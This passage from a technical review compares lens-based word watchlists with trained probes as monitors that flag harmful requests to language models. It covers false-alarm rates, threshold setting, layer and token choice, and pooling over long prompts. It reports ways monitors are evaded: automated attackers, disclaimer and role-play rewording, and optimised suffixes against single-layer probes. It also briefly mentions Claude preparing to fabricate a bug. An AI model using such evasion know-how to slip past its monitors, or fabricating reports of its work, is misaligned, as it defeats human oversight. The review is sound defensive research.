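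Alfano and colleagues generated about a third of their sessions with an automated attacker that tried to get harmful help from a model. In some sessions, another language model invented the results of the commands the agent ran. When tested on sessions with real command results, a probe trained on invented results scored almost as well as one trained on real results (0.892 compared with 0.903).

The synthetic sessions were a poorer substitute for data from other sources. A probe trained only on them scored 0.937 on new synthetic sessions but 0.698 on sessions from deployment and outside vendors. Replacing some of the synthetic data with examples from those sources raised the score on deployment and vendor sessions to 0.836 and lowered the score on synthetic sessions by only 0.007, although the mixed training set was slightly smaller. The gain came from the kind of data, which seems to conflict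 with the small effect of variety in FIBS. The results may differ because the FIBS tests put every case into the same format by ending with a question and a short answer. The FIBS agents were also told to misbehave, so they may be easier to detect than agents that go wrong unprompted.

### Covering a new threat

Adding words to a watchlist takes minutes. Prosvirnin and colleagues stored the top 200 tokens for every layer and prompt, so they can score a new list on old prompts without rerunning the model, as long as the new words are among the stored tokens. The operator then has to reset the threshold, and needs at least a few examples of the new threat to check whether the new words detect it.

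A probe like the one for Beam follows a fixed policy, so covering a new threat requires collecting and labelling examples, then training again. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that accept a new policy as a prompt, but they call this an open problem. Automation already speeds up some of the work. Their automated attacker got Beam to violate the policy on 84 of 100 harmful objectives, using at most 256 queries for each.

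Deciding what counts as harmful may take longer. The cyber policy given to the prompted models has 42 detailed questions, with examples of what to include and exclude. A watchlist is quick to extend partly because its builder can skip these decisions, but the operator then has to make them whenever the watchlist raises an alarm.

Labels can be reused when the model changes. Alfano and colleagues trained on many conversations that other models had produced, running the text through Beam to get Beam's activations. A developer who replaces Beam could run the same text through the new model and retrain the probe on the old labels. A watchlist would need a new lens, and its builder would have to check how the new model splits the listed words into tokens.

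Changing the question is a faster way to retarget a trained FIBS probe. In a second set of agent tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced the more general question with "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" Without retraining, this raised the linear probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 by up to 0.12, with smaller gains for most other combinations. The method only works for threats that the model would have to lie about in its answer. The researchers also chose the question for each set of tests after comparing the results, so labelled examples influenced the wording, much as they can influence a watchlist.

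### Using a watchlist and a probe together

A watchlist can help find examples for training a probe. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a developer wants 100 harmful examples. Without a watchlist, the developer would have to read about 100,000 random requests. Under the bell-curve estimates in the previous section, a harm-word list that flags 1% of harmless requests catches 7% of harmful ones. With that list, the developer would read about 14,000 flagged requests, but the monitor would have to scan 1.4 million. With refusal words, which catch 71%, the developer would read about 1,500 flagged requests out of 140,000 scanned.

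The false alarms also give the probe difficult harmless examples to learn from. But every harmful example found this way already triggers the watchlist, so a probe trained only on these harmful examples may learn to imitate the watchlist. Adding synthetic examples or harmful requests from other sources would reduce that risk.

A developer can also feed lens scores into a trained classifier. Fewer inputs mean fewer weights to fit, so this should help most when labels are scarce. In the invented example above, the classifier with ten lens scores beats the probe on all 5,120 numbers when there are fewer than about 370 examples of each kind. The prompt-injection detector in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* used this design and matched a linear probe on only one of the two models.

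Giving a classifier both a lens score and a probe score may add little. Tillman and Mossing combined a probe's output with the model's own "Yes" and "No" scores, and the combination was not much better than the stronger of the two alone. Both inputs came from the same run of the same model, so they may have contained much the same information. In Anthropic's tests, however, averaging the scores of a probe and a separate text classifier stopped more attacks. A lens score and a probe that read the same activation are closer to Tillman and Mossing's case.

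## How often does each raise a false alarm?

Each monitor's false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the operator chooses. The most important measure is how many harmful exchanges a monitor still catches when its threshold is strict enough for real traffic. That figure is not yet available for harm watchlists. Researchers have measured probes more closely and found that they also flag harmless requests about dangerous subjects, which is the watchlist's main weakness.

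### Rare harm makes small error rates costly

Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and a monitor catches 90 of them. Its workload then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Review time at two minutes per alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% | 36 hours |
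| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% | 6 hours |

Even at 0.1%, the monitor raises eleven false alarms for every correct one. An operator can tolerate that if an alarm only sends the exchange to a second checker, but not if it cuts the user off.

AUROC hides this problem because it equals the monitor's average recall over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, and rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range. A monitor could give its highest scores to 0.1% of harmless exchanges and its next highest to all the harmful ones. Its AUROC would be 0.999, but it would catch nothing at false-positive rates below 0.1%. A second monitor could rank 90% of harmful exchanges above all the harmless ones and score the other 10% at random. Its AUROC would be only 0.95, but it would be far more useful because it would catch at least 90% of harmful exchanges at those same low rates.

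*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that combined a probe with a text classifier to detect high-stakes requests. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught only 64% of the high-stakes requests. The threshold was stricter than necessary, since the monitor flagged just 0.7% of the other requests. In a test of AI agents exposed to prompt injections, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts caught none of the 38 harmful cases when its threshold was set for the same 5% limit.

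Gao also trained a monitor to predict whether a model would refuse a request, this time specifically to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold intended to give a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method isn't proven, because Gao had already seen the test results when trying it and a similar attempt aimed at a 5% rate failed. But the result does show that the monitor with the highest AUROC can perform worse at a low false-positive rate.

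### A threshold needs enough harmless examples, and the right ones

An operator who wants a low false-positive rate needs a large sample of harmless exchanges to set the threshold. Gao notes that an operator who sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample needs at least 59 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 5%. This is because if 5% of harmless cases scored above some level, the chance of drawing 59 in a row below it would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

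Those numbers are minimums, and they don't account for recall. One strange harmless case can push the threshold so high that the monitor misses most harm. With a larger sample, the operator can let a few harmless cases score above the threshold and have the same confidence.

This confidence also depends on future traffic resembling the sample. In the prompt-injection test, Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless cases so that no more than 10% would raise an alarm. On new tasks, the probe flagged 18.7% of harmless cases and the combined monitor flagged 20%. If the new tasks had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of flagging so many.

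The false alarm rate also depends on what the operator counts as one case. Each case in that test was a set of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as an error. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one. An operator who sets a threshold on single exchanges may therefore interrupt far more conversations than expected. Scanning many layers and positions causes additional alarms.

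All of this applies equally to watchlists, whose thresholds also come from harmless traffic.

### A dangerous topic without a dangerous purpose

A watchlist's false alarms typically come from words that are active in the model for harmless reasons. "Poison" might rank highly because a novelist mentions it, a moderator quotes a threat, a nurse asks about an antidote or the model is preparing to refuse. The lens correctly detects the topic in all four cases, and the error is in treating the topic's presence as evidence of a harmful purpose.

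False alarms are easier to avoid when a harm word has a harmless meaning. In "How can I kill a Python process?", a model that understands the sentence could in principle represent "kill" differently from murder. A nurse's question about poison is harder because the nurse means the same thing by the word as a poisoner does. Harm words did poorly in the tests by Prosvirnin and colleagues, even though most of the harmless look-alikes in those tests were of the easier kind.

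Probes could do better, because labelled examples can teach them to ignore a topic that appears in both harmful and harmless requests, but in practice they often haven't learned this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest, which pairs requests like the one about Python with harmful requests containing the same alarming words. The test included 1,319 prompts from the OR-Bench collection that sound harmful but that its moderators judged safe. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of them, so training on one set of look-alikes did not prevent false alarms on requests that sounded alarming in other ways.

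*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) examined the harder kind of look-alike. Language models wrote pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, and Schwarz reviewed each pair by hand. For example, one request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing it for a company that has been attacked. The main set has 70 pairs.

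For each of five models, Schwarz built a difference-of-means probe from 100 openly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. The threshold was set to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. Without changing the probes or thresholds, Schwarz then tested them on XSTest and on the pairs:

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Harmful requests caught, pairs | Harmless requests flagged, pairs |
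| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 94% | 69% |

These probes raised almost no false alarms on XSTest prompts such as "kill a Python process", but they flagged most of the legitimate work. Testing them only on XSTest would have greatly underestimated their false-alarm rate.

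The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much by topic that a harmless request about one topic could outscore a harmful request about another, and a monitor has to use the same threshold for every topic. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%.

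Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad examples flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs made a much larger difference. For the three models that Schwarz tested this way, new probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 4% and 11%. So the activations contained the distinction, but training on the broad examples had not produced probes that used it. But a classifier trained on only the words of the requests in these pairs also reached 0.955, and the activations added no measurable benefit. Some of the improvement may come from wording patterns in the generated pairs that real users would not share.

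A watchlist builder has no equivalent remedy without labels. Adding words for actions, such as "make" or "deploy", may help a little, but a safety engineer uses those words too. Sometimes neither monitor has the deciding fact because it isn't in the text. For example, whether someone has permission to test a company's network depends on a contract.

### A low average rate can hide who gets flagged

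Suppose staff at poison-control centres send 500 of the million exchanges, and a monitor flags every one. This adds only 0.05 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate, so the monitor could still meet an operator's 0.1% target while flagging everything these staff send, even though they have good reason to discuss poison.

Results from real systems suggest that a monitor's overall false-alarm rate can hide a higher rate on some kinds of harmless input. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and two separate text classifiers to each flag 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. In Gao's agent tests, a text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging app Slack. There were only two false alarms, so the exact figures mean little, but both involved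 Slack, which the overall rate doesn't show.

An operator needs a sample of ordinary harmless traffic to estimate how many false alarms the monitor will raise in total, and a sample of legitimate requests on dangerous subjects to check whether particular users will trigger most of them.

### Waiting for more evidence

Some false alarms come from a few high-scoring tokens in an otherwise innocent conversation. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ averages its scores over 16 tokens, but its training still gives most weight to the highest-scoring stretch. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that a probe needs more evidence before it classifies an exchange as harmful.

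During training, their method takes the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and uses their average as the score for the whole exchange:

`exchange score = (sum of the eight highest window scores) / 8`

A harmful exchange then needs high scores in several windows, and a harmless one needs low scores even in its eight most suspicious windows. The method also penalises uneven scores among suspicious windows, but only in harmless exchanges. Evidence in harmful exchanges can be widely separated, and applying the penalty there too made the probes worse.

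At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than a strong existing one. This is a relative gain, so if the existing probe caught half of them, the new one would catch about 68%. AUROC rose from 0.974 to about 0.982, which again shows that a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in recall at a strict threshold.

The eight-window requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows start one token apart. Eight of them can fit into 23 tokens, and a single very high-scoring token raises all 16 windows that contain it. The eight-window average is also used only in training, so the gain must come mostly from the probe's learned weights, which depend less on isolated keywords.

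A watchlist can't benefit in that way because it has no training. Its operator could only add a rule at run time, such as requiring watchlist words in several separate parts of an answer. Suppose a 192-token answer has twelve separate windows of 16 tokens, and the monitor needs hits in three of them. The chances of an alarm would be as follows, if hits in different windows were independent:

| Kind of answer | Chance of a hit in each window | Alarm after one hit | Alarm after three hits |
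| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, with stray watchlist words | 5% | 46% | 2% |
| Harmless, about toxicology | 60% | almost 100% | 99.7% |

The rule removes most accidental alarms but hardly any caused by sustained discussion of poison. It could also miss brief signals, such as the "panic" that appeared at a single comma when Claude was about to fabricate a bug. Prosvirnin and colleagues ran their watchlist tests only on the last position of the prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much a rule like this would help.

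The improved probe has a similar limit. He and colleagues found that it still did worse on professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones. Requiring more evidence helps only if the evidence is about the user's purpose, and a toxicologist may discuss poison at length without intending harm.

### Is an alarm false if the model refuses?

Suppose a user asks for help making a nerve agent and the model refuses. An alarm is correct if the monitor is meant to detect harmful requests, but false if it is meant to prevent harmful answers, because the model didn't give one.

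Standard tests count every harmful request equally, whether or not the model would have answered it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) separated the requests the model answered from those it did not. Karne used 647 harmful requests in several wordings, sampled eight responses to each from Gemma 4 31B, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations.

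When the requests were worded indirectly, all seven monitors in the main comparison caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. A linear probe caught 67% of the requests the model refused but only 21% of those it answered, despite an AUROC of 0.91. This seems to be partly because the model and the monitors respond to the same cues. When a harmful request sounds less harmful, the model is more likely to answer it and a monitor is less likely to flag it.

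Those figures make the result of the earlier arithmetic worse. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the model refuses 90 of those and answers the other 10. With the linear probe's recall, the monitor would catch about 60 of the refused requests and 2 of the answered ones, for an overall recall of 62%. But it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so someone would have to review roughly 5,000 alarms for each harmful answer found.

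#### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats the model's refusals as a detector. Refusing a harmful request counts as catching harm, and refusing a harmless one counts as a false alarm. By this standard, a monitor is worth adding only if it catches more harm than the refusals do at the same false-alarm rate.

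The researchers compared 38 ways of reading activations in 15 open models. The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, most of them reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and vice versa. A typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused.

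One monitor they tested, Latent Guard, compares an activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They took the activation at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the model's reply. The second position is part of the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's. The table gives the median result over the 15 models.

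| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own refusal | The reply | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per group | Activations at the end of the request | 31% |
| Word-count classifier | Text of the request | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text of the request | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | Text of the request | 40% |
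| Eight words that often begin a refusal | Final layer, just before the reply | 31% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 44% |

The method in the eight-word row is the closest to a watchlist. It adds up the probabilities of words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", using the same formula as the log-probability mass rule described earlier. But it reads the final layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token probabilities. It also isn't strictly zero-shot, because the researchers chose the words by how well those words predicted refusals. It did about as well as waiting to see whether the model refused.

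Latent Guard did better than the refusals just before the reply, but that is also where the model may already be preparing to refuse. To find out what each monitor was reading, the researchers looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, they computed

`disagreement score = AUROC(A's monitor, A's refusals) + AUROC(B's monitor, B's refusals) − 1`

If both monitors gave each request the same score, based only on how harmful it looked, the disagreement score would be zero. Among these requests, A refused exactly the ones that B answered, so scores that predicted A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 would predict B's with an AUROC of 0.3. If each monitor instead predicted its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, the disagreement score would be 0.4.

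On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On the reworded requests, no monitor with a score of 0.18 or less reliably beat the refusals. Every monitor that scored at least 0.25 caught more harm than the refusals did, except the eight-word score, which followed the model's refusals most closely. So the monitors that caught more harm did so by detecting the model's inclination to refuse, while those that were fairly independent of it caught no more than the model did.

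A monitor of the second kind inherits the model's mistakes. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma 3 12B refused, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt just before the reply. Llama 3 8B answered, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder".

This result also supports the suspicion that the refusal words tested by Prosvirnin and colleagues were partly detecting refusals to come.

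The comparison depends on which harmless requests set the threshold. When the researchers set it using only harmless requests with alarming words, probes trained on 2,000 examples per group caught about 50 percentage points more harm than the refusals did. But the training had mostly moved the false alarms from one group of users to another. At that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests that imitated the framing of an attack, compared with 4% for the refusals.

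The study also missed some refusals because it searched each reply for standard refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as an answer. In an outside check of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cautious, or refused in different words. The models therefore withheld harmful help more often than the 32% suggests, and some of Latent Guard's apparent advantage comes from refusals the search missed.

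#### Training a probe to predict the answer

A developer who wants to stop harmful answers can train a probe to predict them. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with detecting harmful requests. In one example, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scored this example 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe replies scored it 0.069. Both were right about what they had been trained to detect, but only the second would have avoided an unnecessary alarm.

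The second probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt, so its score is available before the model writes anything. Four other language models judged whether each reply was safe. The researchers kept repeated versions of a request in the same part of the data so that the probe wasn't tested on requests it had been trained on. The AUROC was 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen. On Llama it was still 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so the result there doesn't come only from separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

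This fits the findings of Mishra and colleagues better than it might seem. Activations just before the reply contain information about what the model will do. A monitor that treats an expected refusal as a sign of harm gives its strongest warnings when they are least needed, because the model is already likely to refuse. Training the monitor on unsafe replies instead makes an expected refusal lower the score.

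Whether a probe looks better than a text classifier also depends on what it is meant to detect. In an earlier part of their study, Li and colleagues compared probes with a combined score from three safety models. The probes were better at recognising harmful requests (0.98 against 0.90) but slightly worse at predicting harmful behaviour (0.83 against 0.84). That part of the study had flaws, including item numbers that partly gave away the labels, which the researchers corrected before testing the new probes.

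The reported results for the new probes are AUROC rather than recall at a strict threshold, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the probes would raise in ordinary traffic. Their labels also come from other models, and a probe can learn any mistakes those models share. A watchlist builder could try something similar by subtracting refusal words from harm words. That would reduce alarms on refused requests but still depend on harm words, the weaker of the two lists.

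### Refused attempts can still be worth flagging

Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse adds nothing, which is true if the monitor's only job is to block answers. But Li and colleagues say recognising harmful requests is useful for moderating what users send. An operator may also want to know about failed attempts.

Someone whose request is refused can try again. Suppose the model refuses a person's first 19 harmful requests and answers the 20th. If the monitor catches half of the refused requests, the operator would probably have nine or ten alarms from that account before the harmful answer, and could act even if the monitor missed the last request. However, an adversary who optimises against either kind of monitor can defeat it.

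Counting alarms by account also makes some false alarms matter less. A harmless user who sends 1,000 messages to a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will cause one false alarm on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance of three or more is about 8%. The person making repeated attempts would almost certainly reach three. But a toxicologist's alarms aren't independent, because they all have the same cause, so that account could also reach three within a day. A human reviewer would have to read the conversations to tell the two accounts apart.

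The right threshold therefore depends on what an alarm does. If it only adds a log entry, an operator can accept many alarms on refused requests and learn from the pattern. If it interrupts the conversation, those alarms help little, and the operator has to judge the monitor by how many harmful answers it stops for each harmless user it interrupts.

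## Which layers and token positions should be read?

A watchlist that uses the J-lens works best in the middle of the model, from about 38% to 92% of its depth. Harm probes also tend to do best in the middle, but the exact layer varies, and a developer needs labelled examples to find it. The last token before the answer begins is a good place to read when judging the request itself. To catch harm that develops later, a monitor has to read many more tokens, and its accuracy then depends heavily on how it combines their scores.

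### Lens readouts change with depth

In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The researchers applied the J-lens partway through the word "crookedly". The readout included "arithmetic" and "math" at first, then "nine" in later layers, then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

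This pattern is typical. Readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, name concepts in a long middle band, and then turn into predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues located the band with several measurements, including these three:

- **Next-token matches.** The readout almost never contained the model's next token in the early layers. Matches rose slowly through the middle and jumped near the end.
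- **Concentration.** In the first third, the scores were spread over the vocabulary much like random numbers. After that, a few tokens stood out.
- **Persistence.** In the middle layers, the top word at one position often stayed on top at nearby positions. In the early and final layers this happened little more than chance would predict.

All of these point to a band from about 38% to 92% of depth, though in some models the transitions are more gradual.

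The noise in early layers could mean that the lens fails there, not that the model has no concepts to read. To check without using a lens, the researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation changed in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. So the model's own processing does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain readable concepts, as the R-lens readout of "basketball" at layer 4 suggests.

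The logit lens becomes useful later than the J-lens:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Logit lens | J-lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–33% | Noise | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly noise | Concepts |
| 62–92% | Concepts | Concepts |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token |

A logit-lens watchlist therefore has only a little over half as many useful layers. The choice of lens hardly matters in the last few layers, because all the lenses give nearly the same readout there.

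Someone building a watchlist can use these figures to choose the layers in advance, without labelled examples. Donnelly and colleagues did this by converting 38% and 92% into layers 24 and 58 of their Qwen model. However, boundaries measured on one model may not be ideal for another.

### Choosing a layer for a probe

A probe developer usually trains one probe per layer and keeps the one that does best on labelled validation examples. This works only if the validation examples differ enough from the training examples to show which probes generalise.

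*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B for 55 categories of harm, such as weapons and employment scams, using ten harmful prompts per category and ten safe prompts for comparison. On held-out examples from the same sources, the probes were accurate at almost every layer, averaging about 90%, so this test gave little reason to prefer one layer to another.

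The layers differed much more on unfamiliar data. The researchers combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, then tested them on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems. Most of their probes read what the attention step adds to the residual stream. Those reading the middle layers caught most of the harmful requests, but those reading the earliest and latest layers missed many. The five best layers were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24 out of 32.

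Probes on the residual stream did slightly worse on the unfamiliar data, averaging 60% accuracy over all layers compared with 65%. They caught few of the HarmBench requests at most layers and did best at layers a little below the middle of the model. In a second model, Qwen2-7B, the probes labelled many more of the harmful requests as safe, so choosing a suitable layer can't always make up for a small or narrow training set.

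*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues) found a similar middle range in several Qwen and Llama models, with AUROC often above 0.9 between about 50% and 70% of depth. Its probes were small neural networks instead of linear probes, and they read the last token of the prompt.

But their probes also worked at surprisingly early layers. In Qwen3-4B, detection was poor on the input vectors and improved sharply at the first layer. The harmful training examples were mostly sexual prompts, and the harmless ones were cheerful descriptions of home life. Vocabulary alone may have been almost enough to separate them, which would explain why the probes worked at the first layer.

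Detection differed more between layers when Liu and colleagues reworded the harmful prompts by adding role-play instructions, cheerful phrases or disclaimers, such as a statement that the content was fictional. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a disclaimer before the prompt left detection high in the early layers but greatly reduced it in the deeper ones. A disclaimer after the prompt reduced detection mainly in the middle layers. No layer caught every kind of rewording. This is a problem for developers who use a validation set to pick one layer, because attackers can choose wording that the set doesn't include.

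The best layer can also change from one token position to another. Donnelly and colleagues chose a layer separately for each probe and position, using labels for whether the original model mentioned being tested. Their best probe used layer 51 just before the model's reasoning, layer 25 at the start of the reasoning, layer 36 through most of it, and layer 63, the last layer, at the end. But the probe was close to chance at many of these positions, so some of the variation may be noise.

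### Does reading several layers help?

A monitor that reads several layers should miss less if those layers fail on different prompts. Liu and colleagues kept the layers with a high AUROC, then selected from these one at a time, skipping any that responded to the rewordings too much like a layer they had already chosen. This left five to eight layers per model (layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B). A small neural network then classified the combined activations.

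The combined monitor averaged over 90% accuracy on four sets of test prompts. The researchers didn't report how well the best single layer did on the same prompts, so it isn't clear how much combining layers helped. The exact choice of layers mattered only a little, since replacing them with a weaker group lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.3%.

There is better evidence that monitors are harder to fool when they read several layers. The researchers gave an automated attacker full access to the monitor and let it add text to harmful prompts until the monitor classified them as harmless. The attack always worked against a monitor that read one layer, taking 13 steps on average. It worked at most 58% of the time against a monitor that combined several layers, even with up to 500 steps. An attacker who succeeds more than half the time has still largely defeated the monitor. Changes that lowered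 the evidence of harm in early layers often raised it in deeper ones.

Anthropic's probe for weapons-related exchanges reads every layer, while the Gemini probes described below read one layer, halfway through the model. Neither team tested its design against the other's. With enough training data, reading several layers seems safer, though it takes more computation.

### Before the answer or during it?

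Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a request is the first position where the activation can reflect the whole request. The chat-template tokens that follow mark the start of the model's turn. At the last of these tokens, the activation may also contain information about whether the model is about to refuse.

Donnelly and colleagues compared token positions most thoroughly. The table gives the median AUROC across their four main test sets for the long word lists and for the probe that did best overall.

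| Position | Long word lists | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First token of the user's message | 0.490 | 0.551 |
| Last ten tokens of the message, averaged | 0.541 | 0.532 |
| Last token of the message | 0.496 | 0.508 |
| Just before the reasoning | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.686 | 0.609 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.531 | 0.516 |
| Halfway through | 0.501 | 0.519 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.531 | 0.491 |
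| End of the reasoning | 0.545 | 0.575 |
| Four tokens into the answer | 0.481 | 0.520 |

Both methods did best at the token just before the reasoning and were close to chance a quarter of the way through the reasoning. A likely reason is that, at that token, the model has processed the whole prompt but hasn't started on the details of the task. The token is also the same for every prompt, so differences between tokens can't affect the score.

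Some later positions did better on particular test sets. On real conversations, both methods' scores recovered to 0.65–0.68 at the end of the reasoning. On the reasoning tasks, another probe reached 0.86 four tokens into the answer. Scores within the answer are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude answers where the symbol they were trying to predict had already appeared.

A monitor for harmful requests may show the same pattern, since the request is complete before the answer starts. But a single reading before the answer can miss harm that arises during it. In Anthropic's audits, "panic" appeared in the readout when Claude was partway through its work and about to fabricate a bug.

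A monitor can also read the user's message token by token, which could show which part of a long document is dangerous. Gurnee and colleagues found that after chat training, words for a model's reactions to a message, including safety concerns, can appear in the readout before the message ends.

The words that appear in the readout depend on the task. The researchers gave the model the same passage, preceded by one of two tasks. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the readout as it read the passage. When it was asked to predict the next word, "past" never appeared, although the model still chose a word in the correct tense, so it was using information that a watchlist would have missed. Similarly, a model translating a document about a poisoning might use that fact without "poison" ever ranking highly. A probe could in principle still detect that the document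 describes a poisoning.

### Combining scores over a long conversation

A monitor that reads many tokens has to reduce their scores to one, a step called pooling. There are four common ways to do this:

- **Mean:** average all the scores.
- **Maximum:** take the highest score.
- **Moving window:** average the scores over short stretches, then take the highest average.
- **Attention:** take a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns to assign to each token.

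If s_j is the score of token j, attention pooling computes

`score = Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q · y_j)`

Here y_j is the activation at token j, usually transformed by a small neural network, and q is a list of learned weights. The probe gives a large a_j to tokens it scores as relevant.

Suppose a monitor averages its scores over all tokens and raises an alarm when the mean is above zero. A harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 5 per token, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt with 100 other tokens, the mean is 2, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 900,000 other tokens, the mean is almost exactly −1, and the monitor misses the passage.

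Attention pooling can fail in the same way, because the small weights on many ordinary tokens add up. If each harmful token gets about 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful passage has over 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only about 4% in the long one, so the score drops from 4.99 to −0.74. The maximum score and the highest average over any ten tokens are both 5 in either prompt, but the longer prompt also creates many more chances for a stray high score.

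Google DeepMind ran into these problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues compared pooling rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 short examples and set the thresholds on short examples too. They then tested the probes on long prompts made by adding large amounts of code to shorter requests. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

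The mean and the moving average in this table are linear probes. The others first pass each activation through a small neural network.

| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Maximum | 15% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Maximum, larger version | 10% | 0% | 82% |
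| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes looked reasonable on short prompts but missed nearly all the long attacks. Using the maximum token score caught almost every long attack but raised too many false alarms. The moving average behaved much like a maximum because half of its weight was on the newest token. After a run of tokens scoring −2, a single token scoring 8 would raise it to 3. Averaging within ten-token windows gave a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

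Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed probe for further study. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

Attacks that build up over several turns were harder to detect. The mean missed 63% of them. The moving average missed 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The windowed probe missed 26% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations. An attack is hard to detect from a short window when each message looks acceptable by itself.

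The mean may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. On other datasets, the team's linear probe did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression, probably because the team had tuned the training for larger probes. Better training might have helped on short prompts, but it wouldn't remove the dilution in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Averaging a watchlist's scores over a whole prompt dilutes them in the same way.

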